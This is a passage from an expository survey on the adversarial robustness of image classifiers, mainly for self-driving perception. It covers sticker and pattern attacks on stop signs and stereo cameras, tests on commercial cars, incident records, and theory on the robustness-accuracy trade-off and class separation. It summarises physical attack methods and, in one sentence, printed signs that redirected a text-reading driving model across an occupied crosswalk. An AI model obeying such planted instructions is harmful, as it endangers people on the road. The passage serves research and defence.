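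Even a thin haze can exceed the usual limit of 8/255. If haze replaces 4% of each pixel's value with a light grey of 0.8, a black pixel rises from 0 to 0.032, which is already past the limit. A fog that replaces half of each value with the same grey raises that pixel to 0.4, about 13 times the limit. The model may still give the right answer, since nobody chose the fog to fool it.

Training against small perturbations sometimes helps with natural changes, but it can also hurt. Dong Yin and colleagues at Google found in 2019 that adversarial training made image classifiers better at handling noise and blur but worse at handling fog and low contrast. They traced this to the networks relying less on fine texture, which noise and blur disturb, and more on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog and low contrast disturb. A carmaker could therefore meet a small-perturbation requirement with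 a system that recognizes objects less accurately in fog.

Past failures are a better guide to future failures caused by weather than to those caused by attackers, because a successful attack may attract imitators, while a crash in fog doesn't make fog more common. Fixing the failures that occur naturally also wouldn't remove the ones an attacker could find. Gilmer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on synthetic data in which an attacker could reliably find errors even though the network got fewer than one in 100 million random inputs wrong.

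### Stickers on a stop sign

The last criticism is that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice models form part of larger pipelines, as Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues observe in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Facebook's spam detection, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, has several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques, and a spammer has to beat all of them. The first layers block attacks that rely on large numbers of attempts, and few events reach the deep-learning layer at the bottom. In a car, the equivalent protection would come from other sensors, repeated frames and the software that plans the car's movements.

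The best-known physical attack did not test protection against small perturbations. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in a pattern meant to pass for graffiti. They had built the classifier they attacked and knew all its weights. It read the sign as "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 photographs from fixed positions, and in 84.8% of the frames they sampled from a phone camera on an approaching car. A second classifier mistook the sign for a different speed limit in 80% of photographs and 87.5% of frames.

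The researchers made the classifiers' task easier by cropping the sign out of each picture by hand. With a rougher, partly random crop, the share of images given the attackers' intended label fell to 70% for the first classifier and 60% for the second. The classifiers still mislabeled 90% and 100% of the images, respectively.

A car's camera images don't come cropped to the sign, so the car needs a detector, a network that finds and labels signs in a whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) stated its finding in its title, but Eykholt and colleagues soon extended their method to a detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a sign-recognition system in a commercial car. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) described an attack that places a dotted sticker on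 the camera instead of altering the signs.

The sticker experiment shows that someone can attack a perception model through the physical world. Robustness to small perturbations would probably not have prevented the attack. Suppose the stickers cover a tenth of a 32-by-32 color image and change the values there by 0.5. Each change is about 16 times an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The ℓ2 distance from the original image is about 8.8, roughly five times the distance produced by shifting every value by 8/255.

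Eykholt and colleagues also covered a whole stop sign with a poster printed with a subtler pattern. The poster fooled the first classifier in every photograph and every sampled frame. A robust classifier might well have done better, because the change was fainter and spread over the entire sign.

### Four cars on a rooftop

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, reproduced three published attacks, including the stickers, and tested them on four car models from popular brands. Carmakers keep their own networks secret, so they prepared each attack against two public detectors. They drove each car at 5 miles per hour towards altered stop signs and 25 mph signs on an empty rooftop car park, on sunny afternoons. Not every car reads both kinds of sign, so there were 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector, and they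 tried each three times. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign to the driver.

Two of the 30 combinations worked every time and the other 28 never did, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to an unfamiliar model. Both successful combinations hid a stop sign from the same car, and one used the method behind Eykholt and colleagues' stickers. However, each combination was tried only three times, and an attack that works half the time will fail three times in a row in one case out of eight.

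Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory may be a major reason for the failures. In three of the four cars, the software stored a sign after detecting it for one second, kept it for at least a minute after the researchers had hidden it, and cleared it only when the car passed the spot. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an attack that creates a false sign has to work only once.

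An attack's success rate over many looks can differ greatly from its success rate on one. If a car gets ten independent looks at a sign, an attack that hides the sign in 90% of looks succeeds in all ten only about 35% of the time. An attack that creates a phantom sign in 10% of looks succeeds at least once about 65% of the time. Real looks aren't independent, because the same sticker is in all of them, but Wang and colleagues found a similar effect when they rescored published attacks. Some hiding attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% dropped to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew everything about the model.

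Memory cannot explain all the results, though. The one car without a memory for stop signs resisted all six attacks on them, while the car that missed a stop sign under two of the six had such a memory. Something else must have protected the first car, perhaps a network that differed more from the public ones.

That kind of secrecy lasts only until an attacker obtains the carmaker's neural network. Eykholt and colleagues expected attackers to reconstruct a close copy from the vehicle, but seven years later Wang and colleagues knew of no generally effective way to do so.

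Their tests show that attackers can fool at least one car on the market with visible stickers, but that published attacks rarely carry over to other cars. The tests provide little evidence for or against small-norm robustness, because the changes were again far larger than the radii it covers. They support the critics' view that a model's error rate is a poor guide to what the car will do. However, the memory that helps protect a car when an attacker hides a sign also makes the car easier to fool with a false sign.

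### Stripes and a sudden stop

A stereo camera estimates distance by taking two pictures from slightly different positions. Software matches each small patch in one picture to the same patch in the other and measures how far it has shifted. Closer objects shift more, and a patch with half the shift is twice as far away. On a striped fence many patches look alike, so the software may match a patch to the wrong stripe.

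*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue et al., 2026) showed that an attacker can control this error with plain repeating patterns and no adversarial machine learning. On one commercial camera, obstacles seemed up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than they were. In a real driving test, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a popular autonomous-driving framework, and simulations suggested that this would also work at speeds of up to 40 kilometres per hour. The researchers had projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the system estimated part of it to be closer than it was (University of Florida, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, 2026).

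This is the strongest result for the critics because it shows that an attacker can manipulate perception in a way that small-norm robustness would not have prevented. The pattern is plainly visible, and two of the methods that Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested are classical matching algorithms with no trained weights for adversarial training to adjust. Their remedy was to make the software recognise ambiguous matches and suppress the false depths. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, told the University of Florida that such errors "can also happen naturally", for instance with evenly spaced objects along a road.

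The study gives less reason to rely on the rest of the car to catch the error. Half a second was enough because a driving system that detects a close obstacle has to brake at once, without waiting to confirm it over many frames. The tests also included a model that combines stereo images with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and the university reports the same basic weakness across the sensors, algorithms and models. An extra sensor therefore doesn't guarantee protection, which depends on how the software combines the data from both. An unnecessary stop is usually less dangerous than a missed obstacle, but it can still cause a rear-end collision.

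Simulations and other tests of driving software also give mixed results. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested three published object-hiding attacks in a model of the whole driving system. Weaknesses in the attacks limited their effect on outcomes such as collisions, but the paper then introduced a stronger attack that took the system into account. A system that withstands attacks designed for isolated models may therefore still be vulnerable to one designed for the full system.

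*AD$^2$* (2026) simulated blurred images, electromagnetic interference with the camera and bounded digital perturbations against software that drives directly from sensor data. The software's driving scores fell by up to 99%. Small-norm robustness addresses only the bounded perturbations, and an attacker would need access to the camera's data to use them.

A planner's caution can be a weakness. *Beyond Crash* (2026) points to research in which seemingly harmless road conditions made a cautious planner stop and stay stopped. Newer driving models that read text can also follow the wrong instructions. The Drive's *Research shows how self driving AI can be hijacked* describes printed signs that made one such model choose a left turn through a crosswalk in use. Passers-by could read those signs too, so a limit on pixel changes would be irrelevant.

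### The record of real incidents

Reviews of incidents have found no confirmed case of anyone using adversarial examples to do harm on the road or in a clinic. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no such incident in any field as of early 2023.

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris reviewed eight well-documented "real-world" attacks on machine learning. In six, academics carried out the attack or an outsider reported the weakness to the company. The clearest crime was a fraud against a Chinese government tax system. To get past face recognition, the thieves needed convincing faces rather than small perturbations, so they used stolen photographs and deepfakes. They took $77 million.

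Raff and colleagues also write that hospitals "do not yet seem to suffer from adversarial ML attacks", because criminals can earn more from ransomware with less effort. They add that altering a patient's record would be an easier way to change a diagnosis than altering the scan. This is a good argument about intruders, but it is weaker for a doctor who bills an insurer, because the insurer may want evidence beyond the doctor's word.

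A lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence than it seems. If a car brakes for a phantom obstacle, the driver may see nothing that explains it, and investigators may mistake an adversarial sticker for vandalism. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" when they ask whether real attackers compute gradients.

Raff and colleagues still think that some organisations need robust models, including governments, banks and companies that supply models to others. They also expect attacks to become more attractive as other defences improve. In their case studies, robust methods matter most where an attacker can take a product home and work out how its model behaves, as researchers did with one antivirus program. Anyone can buy a car and do the same, so the argument for exempting most companies from the requirement may not apply to carmakers.

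### Whether a model that fails the easy test must fail the harder ones

Small perturbations might still make a useful first test, on the reasoning that a model that fails on changes too small to see will also fail on larger ones. Whether that holds depends on what the attacker can do.

A model fails the test if at least one of the test's small changes fools it. If a real attacker could make all of those changes, the attacker could fool the model with the same one. This applies to the person streaming the boxing match and the dishonest doctor, who can alter every pixel in any way that leaves the content intact. The model is vulnerable to them even if they never find that change or prefer a cruder one.

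A model could fail a small-perturbation test and still read every stickered sign correctly. Someone with stickers can change part of a sign by a large amount, but can't make the changes the test uses, which add a faint, exact pattern to every pixel of the camera image, including the sky.

The focus on small perturbations also fails for weather, but for a different reason. No adversary picks the fog that will most confuse the model, so how often the model errs in fog matters more than whether some small change to an input could cause an error.

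A network that withstands small perturbations can still fail harder tests. Gilmer and colleagues tested a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to recognize handwritten digits. Other researchers had tried hard to break it with small perturbations, within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, and had failed. When Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background, by as much as they liked, robust accuracy fell to 0%, although a person could still read every digit. They also tried drawing a single line across the image at a random angle. This required no knowledge of the network and typically found an error within about six attempts.

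Small perturbations can still disprove a broader claim of robustness: if a developer says that a model withstands every change that leaves a sign readable, one invisible perturbation that fools the model proves the developer wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the small-perturbation problem as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped that its solutions would carry over to harder problems. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions by 2018 amounted to training directly on the test, and they did not seem to carry over.

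They propose training a model on some kinds of harmless change and testing it on others it has never seen, such as lines, rotations or altered backgrounds. That would be a good test for a car that will encounter unfamiliar weather. It is less reassuring about attackers, who can keep looking for a kind of change that nobody thought to include.

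## The case that robustness must cost accuracy

By the late 2010s, many researchers believed that a robust classifier had to be less accurate on ordinary inputs, no matter how it was trained. Part of the evidence was experimental. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that smaller changes were enough to fool the more accurate ones. On its fitted curve, the ℓ∞ distance to an adversarial example falls from about 0.046 at 60% accuracy to about 0.016 at 80%. A network that can tell similar dog breeds apart has to react to small differences, and an attacker can exploit that sensitivity. But nobody had trained these networks to resist attack, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy, if any, a robust network would lose.

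Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when a network had only a few MNIST digits to learn from, as training on altered copies of images often does. As they added data, the benefit shrank and then reversed. If a shortage of data had caused the loss of accuracy, more data should have reduced it. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) reported that multiple studies had found a significant trade-off.

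### One strong feature and many weak ones

To explain the pattern, Tsipras and colleagues invented a task in which the loss is unavoidable. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and d + 1 features:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise;

x₂, …, x_{d+1} = ηy + random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

The first feature is strong but sometimes wrong. Each of the others is nearly all noise, with a small shift η towards the label. Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01 but leaves the shift at 0.03, so the average has the correct sign 99.9% of the time. The strong feature alone gives 95%, so a classifier trained only for accuracy will rely on the average.

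Now let an attacker change each feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. If the label is +1, the attacker subtracts 0.06 from every weak feature, which moves their mean from 0.03 to −0.03. The average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot change its sign.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

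δp/(1 − p)

against ℓ∞ perturbations of radius 2η or more. With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.01 × 0.95/0.05, or 19%. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy could reach 76%, and one with 95% could reach 95% on both measures. Above that point, each extra percentage point of clean accuracy lowers the ceiling on robust accuracy by 19.

The proof works by counting errors. In 5% of examples, the strong feature points to the wrong label. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes errors on only 1% of all examples, so it must get at least 80% of that 5% right by following the weak features against the strong one. The attacker takes a +1 example whose strong feature is correct and shifts its weak features by 2η. The shifted example has the same distribution as a −1 example with a misleading strong feature, and the classifier answers −1 to at least 80% of those. It is therefore right on at most 20%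 of such attacked examples, which make up 95% of the data, so its accuracy under attack is at most 0.95 × 0.20, or 19%. If some of its original errors fell on examples with a correct strong feature instead, its accuracy under attack would be even lower.

*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) describes this as a result about linear classifiers, but the proof covers every classifier, with any amount of training data. Tsipras and colleagues showed that adversarial training on this task makes a linear classifier drop the weak features and reach 95% clean and robust accuracy, while ordinary training gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy.

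They saw similar behaviour in a linear classifier trained to distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, whereas adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. That supports their account of what adversarial training does, but not the assumption that p is less than 1. If the strong feature were always right, a classifier could use it alone and be perfectly accurate and robust. For photographs, p < 1 would mean that the features an attacker can't reverse are not always enough to identify the object. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people, who presumably rely on such features, score below the best models on some benchmarks. This is weak evidence, since people may score lower because they don't know all of ImageNet's 118 dog classes.

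### Ordinary errors and errors near the boundary

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from an identity that holds for any classifier and any data:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attacker can push across its decision boundary with a change of at most ε. For the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained, the twenty-step attack shows that the boundary error is at least 41.5%, over three times the natural error.

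The identity doesn't force a trade-off, because both errors could be zero, but Zhang and colleagues gave an example in which they can't both be zero. Inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the correct labels alternate between positive and negative in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no errors on unaltered inputs, but its robust error is 100% because every input is within ε of a stripe with the other label. A classifier that always answers "positive" has an error of 50% on unaltered inputs and a robust error of 50%, which is the lowest robust error any classifier can achieve here.

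In this example, an attacker who moves an input into the next stripe changes its correct label, and the classifier that follows the stripes gives the new label correctly. Robust accuracy still counts this as an error because it holds the original label fixed. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (Liu, 2026) calls perturbations that change the true class "relevant" and those that leave it unchanged "irrelevant". A trade-off that depends on relevant perturbations is a poor guide to photographs, since a change of 8/255 hardly ever changes a photograph's true class.

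Zhang and colleagues also turned the identity into a training method, TRADES. An input is either an error or not, so neither kind of error has a gradient that training can follow. They replaced both with smooth substitutes and minimised the average of

loss(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x), f(x′)).

Here f(x) is the network's output on the original image, y is the correct label, and x′ is a perturbed copy. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalises the largest change in output that an attacker can cause with a small perturbation, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The second term does not use the label, so trainers can also compute it on unlabelled images. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues has no separate term for unaltered images. In TRADES, the weight β sets how much accuracy the trainer will give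 up for stability.

An entry based on TRADES won a 2018 robustness competition with about 2,000 submissions. On CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under a twenty-step attack from 26.5% to 50.6% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST, with a radius of 0.1, the same change reduced clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. Zhang and colleagues took these results as confirmation of the trade-off. The results show a trade-off for one network and one training method, but another method might achieve both robustness and clean accuracy, and the small loss on MNIST suggests that the size of the trade-off depends on the task.

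### The geometry of many dimensions

Some theorists looked for limits that would apply to every classifier, whatever features it used. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. Points on the inner sphere, of radius 1, form one class, and points on the outer sphere, of radius 1.3, form the other. A rule that separates the classes at a distance of 1.15 from the centre makes no errors and withstands any ℓ2 change smaller than 0.15.

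A neural network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million random test points, yet an attack that moved points along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from their starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The reason lies in the shape of high-dimensional spheres. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. Those errors are farthest from everything else, on average, when they form a single cap around one pole. On an ordinary globe, such a cap is small and most of the surface is far from it. In high dimensions, almost all of the surface lies close to the equator, so the cap has to reach nearly that far to take in 1% of the area. In n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

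Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For an error rate of 1%, that number is 2.33. The distance is then 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.006 in 150,528, the number of values in a common ImageNet format. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only doubles it.

This result assumes that the data are spread evenly over a sphere and that the classifier makes some errors, so the limit does not apply to a classifier that makes none. It does not assume that the classes are close together. It also doesn't describe a trade-off, because on the spheres a classifier can become much more robust only by becoming more accurate.

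Two related results replace the sphere with broader assumptions. Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues, also in 2018, assumed that a smooth function generates each image from a list of random bell-curve numbers. Such lists concentrate much like points on a sphere, so if a classifier divides them into several sizeable classes, most lie near a boundary. Because the function is smooth, crossing that boundary takes only a small change to the image. This limit applies even to a perfect classifier, since the generator leaves no gaps between classes. In 2019, Elvis Dohmatob assumed instead that the examples within each class concentrate similarly, as in a bell-shaped cloud. A classifier that makes some errors on a class will then fail on most of it once the perturbations are slightly larger than the natural noise in the data.

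Real images may not concentrate this strongly. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of MNIST digits but lay at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from the digits. The errors of an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate were only 1.3 away. The geometry of the digits would allow much more robustness at a similar error rate, although no known classifier had its errors arranged that way. Tsipras and colleagues add that a limit on all classifiers cannot explain why adversarial training makes networks so much more robust than ordinary training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the sphere result as "a warning about geometry" that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

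### Losses that unlimited data cannot remove

Much of the later theory models each class as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud around its own centre. The clouds have no edges, so they always overlap, but overlap alone does not create a trade-off. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives formulas for two round clouds of equal width under ℓ2 perturbations. In this setting, the most accurate classifier is also the most robust if the classes are equally common.

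If one class is rarer, the most accurate classifier and the most robust one differ. Suppose the class centres are at +2 and −2 on a line, each class has a standard deviation of 1, the class at +2 makes up 10% of the data, and an attacker can move any point by 1. The most accurate classifier puts its cut-off at 0.55, with a clean error of 1.2% and a robust error of 8.7%. The most robust one puts it at 1.10, which lowers the robust error to 7.0% but raises the clean error to 1.9%. The attack in effect brings the classes closer together, so guessing the common class more often lowers the robust error.

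Making a model robust can reduce its accuracy even when the classes are equally common, if the data in each class is spread more widely in some directions than in others. Kumano proved this for linear transformers, a simplified version of the networks behind language models, in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (October 2026). The model reads labelled examples from a new task and then classifies another input without changing its weights. It is trained on many such tasks, each with two Gaussian classes in a random orientation and an attacker who perturbs the input to be classified.

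With unlimited tasks and examples, a deep enough model reaches the best possible robust accuracy, but its clean error stays a fixed amount above the minimum. This gap disappears only if there is no attacker or if the clouds are equally wide in every direction that helps separate the classes.

The trade-off comes from how the classifiers weight each direction. When the directions vary independently, the most accurate classifier gives direction i a weight of μᵢ/λᵢ, where μᵢ is the distance of each centre from the midpoint along that direction and λᵢ is the variance. The most robust classifier uses μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ), where τ grows with the perturbation radius. Suppose μ₁ = 1 and λ₁ = 1 in one direction, and μ₂ = 0.2 and λ₂ = 0.01 in another. The most accurate classifier gives the second direction 20 times the weight of the first. Its clean accuracy is 98.7%, but ℓ2 perturbations with a radius of about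 0.2 reduce this to 67.8%. The most robust classifier gives the second direction about twice the weight of the first, and its accuracy is 92.0% on clean inputs and 82.6% under the same perturbations. Like the weak features in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the second direction is informative, but a small perturbation can reverse it.

*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, November 2026) extended the trade-off to a much wider family of data, in which the probability of each label varies over the input space. Where the more likely label switches and soon switches back, a classifier can ignore the switch and make ordinary errors, or follow it and leave nearby inputs open to attack. In the worst case, some trade-off remains even for a classifier built with full knowledge of the data. But the conflict between accuracy and robustness can be mild. In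 one of the paper's examples, requiring the best rate of ordinary learning multiplies the excess robust error by about n^(1/24) for n training examples, which is a factor of 1.8 at a million examples, ignoring constants. Both errors still shrink towards zero as n grows.

Morris and colleagues put a limit on the accuracy lost by classifiers flexible enough to draw any boundary. They proved that if the most accurate boundary is smooth, the most robust one stays within a constant times ε of it, and if it has corners, within a constant times √ε. A small radius ε can therefore move the boundary only a little. The result is less useful in practice because their guarantee for finite data needs more than ε^(−1.5d) examples in d dimensions, which is over 10⁴⁶⁰⁰ for CIFAR-10 images and a radius of 0.1.

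### Classes within reach of each other

In all the proven trade-offs, some examples of different classes lie within the attacker's reach of each other. The stripes touch, and the Gaussian clouds overlap. Zhang, Peng and Yang assume that the data fill the whole input space, which leaves no gap between classes. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, a shift of 2η makes most examples of one class indistinguishable from the misleading examples of the other. Only the sphere result allows a clear gap, and a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists in that case.

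If the data are r-separated for some r larger than ε, no input is within ε of both classes, so an attacker can't make one class pass for another. Yang and colleagues argued that the standard image datasets meet this condition.

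## The case that well-separated classes allow both

Yang and colleagues had a practical reason to question the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. A self-driving car encounters ordinary street signs all day and adversarial ones rarely, if ever. If robustness lowers accuracy on ordinary signs, they wrote, the car's designer may be tempted to install the most accurate classifier and give up robustness altogether. They argued that a classifier can be both robust and accurate, at least on the image datasets researchers normally use.

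### Measuring the gap

A dataset is r-separated if its classes are at least 2r apart. To find the largest r for which this holds, Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image with a different label. The smallest of these distances is 2r. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten equal classes, it is the minimum over 1.125 billion pairs. They used an exact search because an approximate one could miss the closest pair and overstate the gap. They then measured the distance from each test image to the nearest training image with a different label.

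Besides MNIST and CIFAR-10, they measured SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet's photographs grouped into nine broad classes such as dog and cat.

| Dataset | Usual radius ε | Smallest distance within training set | Half of that distance | Smallest distance from test to training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.812 |
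| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.224 |

The attacker's radius ε should be compared with half the distance between two images, because an attacker can start from either one. If a cat and a truck are 0.212 apart, the image midway between them is 0.106 from each, so an attacker with a radius of 0.12 could reach it from either one. Any label a classifier gives that image will be wrong for at least one of them. If the radius is below 0.106, no image can be reached from both. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025), which studies how large a network must be to fit data robustly, defines a dataset's separation as half the smallest distance for this reason.

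Yang and colleagues summarise their results by comparing ε with the full distance between classes, which overstates the margin. Their blog post for UCSD ML, a group at the University of California, San Diego, uses half the distance instead and gives 0.105 as the limit for CIFAR-10, which is still more than three times the usual radius. SVHN has the smallest margin. On the 256-level scale of a digital image, its closest pair of images from different classes differs by 24 levels, so an attacker would need a change of 12 levels to reach the midpoint, and the usual radius is 8.

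These figures leave out a few training images. Yang and colleagues dropped three of SVHN's 73,257 images because one picture appears twice, labelled 1 in one copy and 5 in the other, and one image in the next closest pair has a plainly wrong label. In Restricted ImageNet, three photographs each appear once as a cat and once as a dog, and two other images are very noisy. Leaving these images out seems fair, since no classifier can label both copies of a picture correctly, even without an attacker. A handful of such images hardly affects accuracy, but r-separation depends entirely on the closest pair, so a single labelling mistake can reduce r to zero.

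Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) repeated the measurement in *Adversarial Feature Alignment* and got nearly the same figures for MNIST and CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, they found a smallest ℓ∞ distance of 0.067. Half of that is 0.0335, barely above 8/255. Even the 0.067 figure must exclude some duplicates, because they also report a smallest ℓ2 distance of 0, which is only possible if identical pictures have different labels.

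### The same images with random labels

As a control, Yang and colleagues assigned labels at random and again measured the smallest distance between training images with different labels. It fell from 0.737 to 0.231 on MNIST, from 0.212 to 0.125 on CIFAR-10, from 0.094 to 0.012 on SVHN, and from 0.180 to zero on Restricted ImageNet. They concluded that images of different classes are farther apart than images of the same class.

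The control also weakens the argument, because the classes in CIFAR-10 and MNIST would count as well separated even if their labels were random. With random labels, half the smallest distance on CIFAR-10 is 0.0625, twice the usual radius. On MNIST, it narrowly exceeds a radius of 0.1.

Most of the separation between classes comes from the images being different pictures, regardless of what they show. Two different photographs are nearly always far apart in ℓ∞ distance because they differ a lot in at least one pixel value. On average, a CIFAR-10 training image is 0.479 from its nearest neighbour of another class, and assigning the labels at random lowers that average only to 0.476.

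### A classifier that is both accurate and robust

Suppose the classes are r-separated. Yang and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists by constructing one. For an input x, it computes a score for each class:

score for class i = (distance from x to the nearest member of class i) / r.

It then outputs the class with the lowest score. A class includes every image that could belong to it, not just those in a training set.

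These scores cannot change quickly. If an attacker moves x by a distance d, its distance to the nearest cat changes by at most d, by the triangle inequality. It can't grow by more than d because one route to that cat goes back through the starting point, and the same reasoning limits how much it can shrink. Each score therefore changes by at most d/r, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/r, and a move of length r changes it by at most 1.

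The scores also start well apart. A cat image belongs to the cat class, so its distance to that class is 0 and its cat score is 0. Every other class is at least 2r away, so every other score is at least 2. After any move shorter than r, the cat score is still below 1 and the others are still above 1, and the classifier still answers "cat". The same holds for every image of every class, so robust accuracy at radius r is 100%. (A move of exactly r can produce a tie if two classes are exactly 2r apart.)

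For example, suppose cats occupy the points from 0 to 2 on a line and dogs occupy the points from 6 to 9. The gap is 4, so r is 2.

| Position | Distance to cats | Distance to dogs | Cat score | Dog score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | cat |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | cat |
| 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | cat |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | tie |
| 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | dog |
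| 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | dog |

If an attacker moves the cat at 2 by 1.5, it lands at 3.5, which the classifier still labels "cat". A second classifier that switches from cat to dog at 2.1 also has perfect clean accuracy, but an attacker can fool it by moving the same cat just over 0.1. The two classifiers differ only in where they put the boundary in the gap between the classes. No example lies in that gap, so robustness doesn't reduce accuracy here.

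### From every possible image to a training set

A classifier can't measure distances to every possible cat image, because nobody has a list of them. If it measures distances to the training images instead, it becomes the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. Yang and colleagues state that the two classifiers coincide only with unlimited data or full knowledge of the classes.

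The difference can be large. Suppose cats occupy the points from 0 to 20 and dogs start at 24, so r is again 2. If the only training examples are a cat at 5 and a dog at 24, a new cat at 18 is 13 from the training cat and 6 from the training dog, so the nearest-neighbour classifier labels it a dog. The classifier makes this error even though the classes are well separated, because the cats are too spread out for one example to represent them.

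Park and colleagues argue that separation between classes is not enough, and that each class must also be compact compared with the gap between classes. None of the datasets they measured meets that condition. They found that, even without an attacker, the nearest-neighbour classifier under ℓ∞ distance labels only 18.23% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while guessing would get 10%. On MNIST it gets 78.92%.

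Their result shows only that one simple rule learns badly from 50,000 examples, not that the trade-off is inherent in the images themselves, as they conclude. Ordinary networks trained on the same images exceed 90% clean accuracy, so the images contain the information needed to classify them, and a classifier that uses it robustly might still exist.

More data would eventually make the nearest-neighbour rule robust. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) proved that if some classifier is robust at ℓ∞ radius δ, then 37 × ⌈1/δ⌉^d training examples are enough for the nearest-neighbour classifier to average at least 99% robust accuracy at radius δ/2. Here d is the number of input values, and the brackets mean rounding up. For CIFAR-10 and a δ of 0.106, that comes to 37 × 10³⁰⁷² images. Far fewer might be enough, because real photographs fill only a tiny part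 of the space of possible images, but the theorem doesn't give that number.

Robust training seems to make networks behave somewhat more like nearest-neighbour classifiers. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Predictions on OOD Images via Nearest Categories*, withheld one class during training, then counted how often a network gave images of that class the label of their nearest training image in ℓ2 distance. On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks did so 24% of the time and robustly trained ones 34–37%, compared with about 11% by chance. The withheld images lay far outside the perturbation radius used in robust training, so its effect on the networks' predictions extended well beyond that radius. Nearest neighbours classify CIFAR-10 poorly, but on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images, a network was more likely to be right when it agreed with the nearest neighbour.

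### Deleting examples that are too close

Some of the same researchers had earlier written of class separation that "we clearly cannot hope for such separation in most real datasets" (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019, *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*). They proposed creating it by deleting training examples, a method they called adversarial pruning.

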